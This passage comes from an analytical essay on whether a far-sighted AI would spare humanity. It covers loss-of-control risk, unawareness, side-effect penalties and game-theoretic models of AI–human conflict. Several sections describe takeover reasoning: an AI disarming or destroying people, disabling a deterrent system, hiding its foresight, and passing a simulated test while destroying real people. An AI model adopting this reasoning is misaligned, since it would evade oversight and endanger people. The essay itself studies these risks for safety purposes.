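An agent that leaves people's land and energy alone for ten years gives up what it could have produced with those resources in that time. How much this loss matters depends on the agent's patience. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, the same output is worth 61 per cent as much if it arrives ten years later. The delay would matter very little to a perfectly patient agent with billions of years ahead of it.

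Patience doesn't help with the risk of losing control, though. A constant yearly risk reduces the value of later benefits just as a discount rate does, so a perfectly patient agent facing a 2 per cent yearly risk behaves much as if it discounted at 2 per cent. The agent can also use what it learns only if it is still in control afterwards. The last column of the table shows the increase in expected value that learning must bring to make a ten-year wait worthwhile.

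| Yearly risk of losing control | Share of the stake lost over ten years | Increase in value needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 10 per cent | 11 per cent |
| 2 per cent | 18 per cent | 22 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 40 per cent | 67 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 65 per cent | 187 per cent |

A young AI would probably run a higher risk by waiting, because its developers might still be able to switch it off and another laboratory might be about to finish a stronger system. A mature AI with no rivals could wait at almost no risk, but it would have nothing left to learn. Turchin's advice to postpone irreversible acts therefore works best for an agent that is secure but still has much to learn.

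An agent could disarm people without killing them, and then study them for as long as it liked. People would survive, but they might no longer have a working society. A society under guard might also never develop whatever the agent was waiting to discover.

### Benefits the agent hasn't conceived

So far the agent has at least known what it was unsure about. A landowner in 1650 deciding whether to drain a bog could weigh the peat and wildfowl against the hay he would grow there. He couldn't have considered that the bog contained thousands of years of pollen, from which scientists would one day work out the history of the climate. He left this benefit out of his calculation because he had never thought of it, not because he thought it unlikely.

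Decision theorists call this condition unawareness. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, modelled how an agent's beliefs should change when it discovers a possibility it had never considered. Their rule is that the relative probabilities of the old possibilities stay the same. As *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) puts it formally, for any two events E and F that the agent already knew about,

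P₁(E) / P₁(F) = P₀(E) / P₀(F)

where P₀ is the probability before the discovery and P₁ the probability after it. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that people will be useful as workers and a 40 per cent chance that they will only be a nuisance. It then thinks of a third possibility and gives it 25 per cent. The first two fall to 45 and 30 per cent, which keeps the ratio at 3 to 2. In ordinary Bayesian updating, evidence rules possibilities out and their probability goes to those that remain. Here probability moves the other way, from the old possibilities to the new one. A discovery may also bring evidence about the old possibilities, in which case their ratio can change too.

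The rule specifies how the agent adjusts after a discovery, but it doesn't specify how likely the new possibility is, and it gives the agent no reason to hold back beforehand. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) notes that the 2013 model left out beliefs about becoming aware of new possibilities. An agent that fits that model doesn't expect to learn about benefits it hasn't imagined, so it won't wait for them.

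*Awareness of unawareness* (Karni and Vierø, 2017) added such beliefs. The model's agent assigns a probability to discovering consequences it can't yet imagine, and a utility to those consequences, even though they may not exist. This describes a young AI that knows its picture of the world is incomplete.

Such an agent might wait, but its decision would depend on how much it guesses an unimagined use for people would be worth, and it has almost no basis for that guess. Suppose the agent in the earlier example thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that people have some valuable use it can't imagine. If it guesses that this use would be worth 300, it destroys them, because waiting is worth 98. If it guesses 400, it waits, because waiting is worth 106. It may also expect unimaginable benefits from whatever it would build in people's place, so allowing for such benefits doesn't automatically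 favour sparing people.

An agent could also know about a benefit without realising that people could provide it. Karni and Vierø distinguish discovering a new consequence from discovering that a known act can lead to a known consequence. For example, a machine might want better mathematics but never consider that a surviving human society could supply it.

The value of a whole society is especially easy to miss, because much of it comes from how people and institutions work together. Someone who studied Europeans one at a time in 1450 would have found few signs of vaccines or computers, and so would someone who watched the whole continent for ten years. If a benefit takes 300 years to appear, an agent with a 2 per cent yearly risk of losing control has about a 0.2 per cent chance of still being in charge when it does. The benefit would have to be more than 400 times as valuable as acting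 now to justify the wait.

People could try to tell the agent what it has overlooked. An AI trained on human writing would already know most of the uses for humans that anyone has thought of, and Turchin's message would give it further reasons to spare them. One reader objected that Turchin's arguments would be weak evidence because he had such a strong motive to argue against extermination. Turchin replied that some of his arguments, such as an offer of ten paperclips in return for his life, don't depend on his motives. The reader answered that Turchin could also be insincere about a deal.

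*Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) discusses a similar problem for reverse Bayesianism. Someone may point out a new possibility for strategic reasons, and the listener should take those reasons into account when forming beliefs. But even an agent that distrusts the speaker can then investigate the possibility, which it could not have discovered by calculating with the possibilities it already knew.

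### Building in caution before understanding

Designers have tried to make AI systems careful with things whose value the systems don't understand. Much of the early work was on programs trained by reinforcement learning. If a robot is rewarded only for carrying a box across a room, and a vase stands in the shortest path, the robot has no reason to go round the vase, even if it foresees that the vase will break.

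Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the reward when the agent makes other states of the world harder to reach:

penalty = (1/N) × Σ max(R(b, s) − R(c, s), 0)

Here *c* is the current state and *b* is a baseline, such as the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing. N is the number of possible states *s*, and R(x, s) measures how easily the agent could get from x to s. In the simplest version, R is 1 if the agent can get there and 0 if it can't, so the penalty is the share of states that the agent has put out of reach. If breaking the vase rules out 5 of 100 states and burning down the house rules out 90, the penalties are 0.05 and 0.9, and the robot doesn't need to know what vases are for to calculate them.

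Krakovna and colleagues tested the penalty in small grid worlds, scoring behaviour from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (best). In one grid, a box blocks the agent's way to its goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it is stuck for good, but a slightly longer route leaves it movable. Without a penalty, the agent scored 0. It also scored 0 with a cruder penalty that depended only on whether it could return to the baseline state, because both routes made that impossible. With the relative reachability penalty, it scored close to 1.

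Another grid contains a dish of sushi on a conveyor belt, with a hungry diner at the end. When the baseline was the starting state, the agent took the sushi off the belt to stop the diner eating it, since eating is irreversible. An agent that tried to prevent all irreversible losses might treat human society the same way. People burn fuel, have children and grow old, and an agent could prevent most of this only by stopping them from living as they choose. Krakovna and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing the world with how it would have been if the agent had done nothing.

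*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposes attainable utility preservation, which penalises an agent for changing how well it could pursue other goals. Designers may have specified the wrong reward and want to correct it later, so the agent should remain able to pursue the right goal even without being told what that goal is. Turner and colleagues chose the other goals at random and found that five were enough. They penalised gains in ability as well as losses, because an agent that avoids being switched off keeps abilities it would otherwise have lost.

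A third approach, from *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020), rewards the agent for staying able to carry out tasks it might receive later. The paper tests this in grids where an agent collects coins and can save time by pushing boxes into places where it can't get them back. An ordinary agent caused two such side effects per round in a grid with two boxes and three in a grid with three. The exact version of the method caused none in the two-box grid but ran out of memory on the larger, three-box grid. An approximate version averaged 0.53 side effects with two boxes and 1.04 with three.

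*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) provided a harder test, a game in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules and small disturbances can spread. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) applied attainable utility preservation to four tasks in the game. They used just one other goal, which a program had generated without human guidance.

| Task | Side effects, compared with an ordinary agent | Reward, compared with an ordinary agent |
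|---|---|---|
| Adding cells, easy version | 28 per cent | Higher |
| Adding cells while others appear at random | 39 per cent | 111 per cent |
| Adding cells among more fragile patterns | 63 per cent | Lower |
| Removing cells | About 75 per cent | Similar |

When Turner and colleagues made the penalty too strong, the agent stopped moving altogether.

These methods partly avoid the problem of unawareness, because an agent can preserve a vase without conceiving of any use for it. But the penalty covers only differences that the agent's model of the world represents. If the model treats a free society and a captive population as the same state, turning one into the other incurs no penalty. A large enough reward also outweighs any fixed penalty. Krakovna and colleagues said in 2018 that the exact form of relative reachability was impractical beyond grid worlds. *Calibrating Conservatism for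 Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adjusts the strength of a similar penalty after each failure, which helps only if people survive the failure.

### What recent AI agents do

Researchers now study side effects mainly in agents built from large language models, which can send emails, edit files and book flights. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), they have mostly tested finished systems rather than changed how developers train them.

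*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of nearly identical tasks. The agent should act in one task of each pair, but the other includes a reason not to, such as conflicting evidence or a missing detail. An agent that chose without looking at the content would get both tasks right at most a quarter of the time. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both right 59.5 per cent of the time, and 13 of the models scored below 50 per cent. Skill at carrying out tasks was a poor predictor of whether a model held back when it should.

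In simulated tests, when a user asked to cancel a booking and get a window seat on the next flight, some models cancelled first and only then found that no suitable seat was available. Premise 5 fails here on a small scale, even though the models could easily have checked beforehand. A young AI could make the same kind of mistake, though an agent with unlimited foresight couldn't.

There is some evidence that language models treat irreversible acts differently. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) compares how often 13 agents took reversible and irreversible actions. In one condition, four of them acted 21 to 44 percentage points more often when the action was reversible. This caution is sensible, but it was far from universal.

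Penalties can help these agents too. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), agents could do one team favours that risked harming another, absent team. A penalty for such harm reduced the harm rate among risky favours from 43.9 to 24.1 per cent. The agents became safer partly by granting fewer favours, with the share granted falling from 77.5 to 70.5 per cent.

*Designing for Doubt* (2026) warns that an irreversible action early in a task limits every later correction. *Revisable by Design* (2026) argues that once an agent has done something it can't exactly undo, no algorithm can avoid the work of putting it right, and some acts can't be put right at all. Designers can reduce this work only by making the agent's tools more reversible or by moving the irreversible steps to the end of the task.

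A young AI's caution would also have to survive as the AI improved itself. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) followed agents that rewrote their own programs over 12 generations. In tasks that required consent, safety fell at first and recovered after the researchers widened the tests that new versions had to pass. A guard that blocked unauthorised actions also worked, but some rewritten programs then failed to do work they were allowed to do.

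## What foresight does when humans can respond

All five premises treat the agent as the only one making choices. But people can threaten it, bargain with it or attack first, and they might do so differently if they knew it could predict them. Game theory studies situations like this, in which each side's best choice depends on what the other does. In some of them, an agent does worse because it has foresight.

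### Playing Chicken against a predictor

In *Superior Beings*, Brams (2007) asks how a being with supernatural powers would fare in games against an ordinary person. He lets the players talk but not make binding agreements. One of the games is Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve.

Suppose an agent and humanity want the same valley. Each can swerve, which means giving up its claim, or go straight, which means insisting on it. If both go straight, they fight a war that ruins them. The table ranks the outcomes for each side from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with the agent's rank first.

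| | People swerve | People go straight |
|---|---|---|
| Agent swerves | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| Agent goes straight | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

If people know that the agent can predict their choice, they should go straight. The agent will foresee this and swerve, because swerving gives it 2 and a war gives it 1. People then get their best outcome because of the agent's foresight. If they planned to swerve instead, the agent would go straight and leave them with 2.

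Brams calls this the paradox of omniscience. There are 78 different games in which two players each have two strategies and rank all four outcomes without ties. In *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves*, a chapter of the book, he identifies Chicken and five other games in which the ordinary player can use the paradox to get their best outcome. In two more games, the ordinary player gets only their second-best outcome, and the omniscient player's foresight prevents both players from reaching an outcome they would prefer.

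The paradox depends on people knowing about the agent's foresight. If they thought it was guessing, they would have to worry that it might go straight too. They might find it hard to tell whether it was guessing, because in many of the games Brams analyses, a superior being does no better than an ordinary player. An agent that expected to play Chicken would have a good reason to hide how much it could foresee.

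Foresight does protect people here, but for a different reason than the one given in the foresight argument. The agent gives way because it foresees a ruinous war, even if it sees no value in human society. The protection disappears if people can't do the agent much harm. An agent that could win the war easily would rather fight than give up the valley, so it would go straight whatever people did, and people who understood this would swerve.

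### Throwing away the steering wheel

A driver can win at Chicken by ripping out the steering wheel while the other driver watches. Collins writes in *Strategic moves and commitment* that threats and promises work only if the other side believes them. An agent with complete foresight would already know whether people would follow through, so they couldn't bluff it and wouldn't have to prove their commitment.

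The hard part for people is committing to fight. If the agent entered the valley, people would rather back down at the last moment than fight, and the agent would foresee that. They would need something that left them no choice, such as a system that automatically destroyed the agent's data centres if the agent entered. Governments would have to accept the risk of a false alarm and agree never to dismantle the system.

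The agent could also look for a way to disable the system, and it would know which available act, if any, would work. A commenter on *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* says that God would lose at Chicken and concludes that God, if he exists, doesn't play it, and would refuse or change the game if someone tried to make him. Disabling the system would be one way to change the game.

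Alternatively, the agent could commit first by adopting a rule of going straight whatever it foresees. If people learned of the rule and believed the agent would follow it, they would swerve. But people are much worse at prediction than the agent, so it would have to show them that it couldn't change the rule.

*The Commitment Races problem*, a forum essay, describes what could happen if both sides think this way. Agents that choose acts for their consequences want to commit themselves as early as possible, but committing too early can be disastrous. *Open-minded updatelessness* adds that the first advanced AIs might commit themselves before thinking carefully. For instance, an AI might demand most of a resource without realising that the other side would rather fight than accept an unfair share.

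A quasi-omniscient agent wouldn't make that mistake, because it would know how people would respond to any commitment it made. But people already exist, so they could commit themselves before the agent is switched on. The agent might then do better with a general policy of ignoring commitments that people make only because they expect it to give way. People who knew about the policy would gain nothing by committing themselves. If they did so anyway, the agent would have to fight a war it could have avoided, or abandon the policy.

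Brams has a different solution, the theory of moves. In *Game theory and the Cuban missile crisis* (2001), he argues that real opponents rarely make a single choice at the same time. They start from some position and take turns changing it until the player whose turn it is decides to stop.

Suppose both sides have swerved, so each has 3. If the agent now goes straight, it has 4 and people have 2. People respond by going straight, which leaves both sides with 1. The agent then swerves, which gives it 2 and people 4, and people stop there. An agent that sees this far ahead keeps the original compromise, because going straight would eventually leave it with 2 instead of 3. People can reason the same way, so the compromise is stable.

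The theory of moves assumes that a position affects a player's payoff only if the game ends there. This may be reasonable for a blockade, which a government can lift, but drivers can't move again after a collision. If the war over the valley ended human society, people couldn't make the next move. The method therefore doesn't apply to the irreversible act that the foresight argument is about.

Jordan (2023), in *Game theory and omniscience*, argues that the paradox has no resolution in normal games. He finds that omniscience helps players in some games and hurts them in others. It helps, for example, when players get bad results by trying too hard to help each other. Two friends might each stay home to let the other have the last seat in a car, so the seat goes empty. An omniscient friend would foresee that the other was staying home and take the seat.

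### When both sides know the last day

Cooperation usually depends on people expecting to need each other later, which gives them a reason to behave well now. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, knowing exactly when the relationship will end can remove that reason. In each round, the agent and people choose whether to cooperate or defect (cheat the other side). Each pair of payoffs lists the agent's first.

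| | People cooperate | People defect |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Agent defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* explains that each side does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Two rational players therefore each get a payoff of 1, though each would have gotten 3 if both had cooperated.

Now suppose both sides know they will play exactly 100 rounds. In round 100 there is no future to protect, so both defect. In round 99 both know the other will defect in round 100 anyway, so cooperating can't earn any reward and both defect again. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to round 98 and so on back to round 1. Each side ends up with 100 points instead of 300.

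The reasoning requires each side to be rational, to know that the other is rational, to know that the other knows this, and so on. If people instead cooperated in the first round and then copied the agent's previous move, an agent that foresaw this would cooperate for 99 rounds and defect in the last. That would give it 302 points, compared with 104 for defecting throughout.

Patience can support cooperation if there is no known last round. Suppose each side cooperates until the other defects, and then defects forever. Mutual cooperation earns each side 3 points a round, while defecting earns 5 points once and 1 point in each later round. If a point in the next round is worth δ points now, cooperating is worth 3/(1 − δ) and defecting is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when δ is 0.5 or more. When δ is 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 points and defecting is worth 14.

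The value of δ can also include the chance of another round. But a quasi-omniscient agent knows when, if ever, the relationship will end under each plan, so for this agent only a relationship with no end works like an indefinite one.

Cooperation might still continue if people don't know when the game will end. Suppose the game has a 10 per cent chance of stopping after each round, and only the agent knows which round will be the last. It cooperates until that round and then defects. People who understand this still do better to cooperate until the agent defects, because they can expect 27 points, compared with 13.6 from defecting at once.

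In that calculation, people score 0 points in the last round, but their score should be much lower if the agent destroys them. If they would lose more than 13.4 points by being betrayed, and could avoid this by defecting early, they would defect at once.

The ability to destroy people also changes the effect of patience. In the ordinary game, an agent that defects gets only 1 point a round from then on, because people retaliate. If it could eliminate people and get 4 points a round from their land, defecting would be worth 41 when δ is 0.9, compared with 30 for cooperating. A higher δ would widen the gap. Patience supports cooperation only when people can punish the agent or when it needs them.

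### Does shortsightedness help?

Knowing which round is last can undo cooperation, so less foresight might sometimes be better. In *Learning Limited Forecast Equilibria* (1998), the economist Philippe Jehiel describes players who forecast a fixed number of moves ahead and choose what is best for them over that period. Their forecasts for those moves are correct, including forecasts of what would happen if someone made an unexpected move.

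*Limited Foresight May Force Cooperation* (Jehiel, 2001) applies a version of this idea to repeated games in which players discount the future. Each player forecasts what everyone will do for a limited number of periods. Their assessment of their payoffs beyond that point depends on their state of mind, which varies at random. Jehiel works out every equilibrium in which the limited forecasts are correct after any history of play. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, he finds that limited foresight can lead the players to cooperate all the time, and that they never defect all the time in equilibrium.

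The second half of this result differs from the standard theory, in which permanent defection is always a possible equilibrium. But Jehiel doesn't show that shortsighted players always cooperate fully, or that seeing further always makes players cooperate less. His players are also equals in a game that continues whatever they do, so we can't infer from the result how a shortsighted agent would treat people it could wipe out.

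*Three steps ahead* also describes a model in which limited foresight can persist. Two players play a repeated prisoner's dilemma of uncertain length, and each chooses how long before the end they will learn when it is. Each player also has some chance of discovering how far ahead the other can see. If that chance is neither too low nor too high, a mix of players who look one step ahead and players who look three steps ahead can be stable. This mix is the only evolutionarily stable pattern in which players cooperate efficiently at the start.

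### Fully informed sides can still fight

Wars are puzzling because they destroy things that both sides want. Suppose two countries dispute a gold mine worth 10, each has an even chance of winning, and fighting would cost each of them 1. Each expects to get 4 from a war, so both would do better by splitting the mine evenly and getting 5 each.

In "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why two sides don't always agree on such a split. One reason is that each side has private information about its strength and an incentive to bluff. An agent with complete foresight can't misjudge people this way, though people can still misjudge the agent. Another reason, called the commitment problem, is that a side may be unable to commit itself to a deal it would later want to break. This can cause a war even if both sides know everything.

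Robert Powell analysed the problem further in "War as a Commitment Problem" (2006). Suppose one side, *r*, is getting stronger and the other, *d*, is getting weaker. Let M(t) be what a side could expect to secure by fighting in year t, and B the present value of everything the two sides have to divide. The weakening side attacks if

δM_r(t+1) − M_r(t) > B − [M_r(t) + M_d(t)]

where δ is how much next year's benefits are worth now. The left side measures how much power is shifting towards *r*. The right side is what the two sides would save by not fighting. If power shifts by more than peace would save, *r* can't offer enough this year to make up for what it could take next year.

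Suppose the valley yields a harvest worth 1 every year, and δ is 0.9. All the harvests together are then worth 10. A war would destroy a fifth of this, leaving 8 for the winner. People have a 70 per cent chance of winning this year but will have only a 10 per cent chance next year, because the agent is improving so fast.

| | Value of fighting this year | Value of fighting next year | Next year's value, seen from now |
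|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 0.3 × 8 = 2.4 | 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 | 0.9 × 7.2 = 6.48 |
| People | 0.7 × 8 = 5.6 | 0.1 × 8 = 0.8 | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 |

People attack because the shift in power, 6.48 − 2.4 = 4.08, is larger than the 10 − 8 = 2 that peace would save. The most the agent can credibly offer them is 10 − 6.48 = 3.52, which is less than the 5.6 they expect from fighting now. A permanent deal that gave people 6 and the agent 4 would be better for both than fighting, but people know the agent would be able to take more next year.

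Foresight doesn't solve this problem, because neither side is mistaken about anything. The agent foresees the attack, which may give it a reason to strike first. It might then destroy human society even though it would have preferred to share the valley.

The agent could avoid war by growing more slowly. If people's chance of winning fell only from 70 to 60 per cent, power would shift by 0.48, which is less than the 2 that peace would save. The agent could also rewrite its own goals so that it would always want to keep the deal, as Bostrom suggests an agent might. Both solutions work only if people can check what the agent has done.

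Simon Goldstein applies this theory of war to AI in "Will AI and Humanity Go to War?". He argues that both of the problems Fearon described are especially likely with AI that has broadly human abilities. People struggle to measure what AI systems can do or to understand how they work, and the systems might improve very suddenly. Countries at war can limit the fighting by stopping at an obvious point, such as a river, but AIs and people might not find the same points obvious. Goldstein recommends measuring AI capabilities better, capping how fast they improve, making AI systems more like humans and letting them take part in democratic politics.

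Better measurement would reduce the danger from misjudgement, but it wouldn't help in the valley, where both sides already know the odds. A cap on improvement would help there, if people could enforce it.

In "AI Rights for Human Safety", Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that people and AIs with conflicting goals would by default face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best strategy is to destroy or permanently disempower the other. Giving AIs a right not to suffer needless harm, like the protection some animals have, would do little to change this. Salib and Goldstein instead propose letting AIs own property, make contracts and sue for damages. The two sides could then make many small trades, and the gains from continuing to trade could exceed the gains from war.

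The proposal is most promising for AIs that need human partners and can't easily defeat them. Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that trade will remain worth more to an agent than people's land. Courts can protect a contract only while someone can enforce their judgments, and an AI that owned property could use its profits to become stronger. A quasi-omniscient agent would also know what day it would stop gaining from trade, though even a temporary peace would give people more time.

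### Traps, tests and witnesses

Several of the 2023 open letter's reasons for sparing humanity are about how others might respond. The AI's designers might have hidden code in it that would harm it if it attacked people. The letter points out that armies have often faked retreats to lure overconfident enemies, and it suggests that one of the AI's creators might be as talented as John von Neumann, a founder of game theory. The AI might also be in a simulation that tests its intentions. If it killed people and took their property, other AIs might not trust it, and aliens might punish it.

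Such possibilities could sway an agent that wasn't sure about them. Suppose that sparing people would take up a ten-billionth of its resources, and that there is one chance in 100 million that some stronger power would punish their destruction by taking everything it has. The expected loss from punishment is a hundred times what the agent would save by destroying them, so it spares them. An agent with complete foresight would spare them only if the punishment were coming.

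| Reason for sparing people | When it still applies to an all-knowing agent |
|---|---|
| A hidden trap | The trap exists, and the agent can't disarm it cheaply |
| A simulated test | The agent is in a simulation, and whoever runs it would punish or reward it |
| The trust of other AIs | They exist, would find out, and would treat the agent worse as a result |
| The reaction of aliens | They exist, would find out, and could do the agent serious harm |
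| The example it sets for AIs it builds | They would copy it and turn on the agent, and it couldn't build safer ones |

The hidden trap loses most of its deterrent effect. People would have to build a trap that worked even if the agent knew about it, and a trap the agent only imagined would no longer protect anyone.

A simulated test also fails if the agent can tell the simulation from the real world. An agent with complete foresight would know which one it was in, because destroying people would have different consequences in each. It could spare the simulated people, collect its reward and destroy the real ones, so the testers would learn nothing from its good behaviour in the simulation.

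The argument from reputation holds up best, because an agent that knows it has witnesses still has to deal with them. But it might have easier ways to win their trust. Other AIs would mainly want to know whether it would keep its agreements with them, and they may not learn much about that from how it treats people too weak to punish it. An AI that could prove its intentions by opening its code to inspection wouldn't need to keep humans as evidence. Witnesses who knew that it could foresee everything might also conclude that it had spared people only because it expected to be watched.

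The witnesses would have more influence if they cared about people themselves. A powerful AI that wanted humanity to survive could commit itself to attacking anyone who destroyed it. An all-knowing agent would foresee the attack and leave people alone unless it could win without heavy losses. The other AI would use the paradox of omniscience on humanity's behalf, but people would depend on that AI to keep caring about them.
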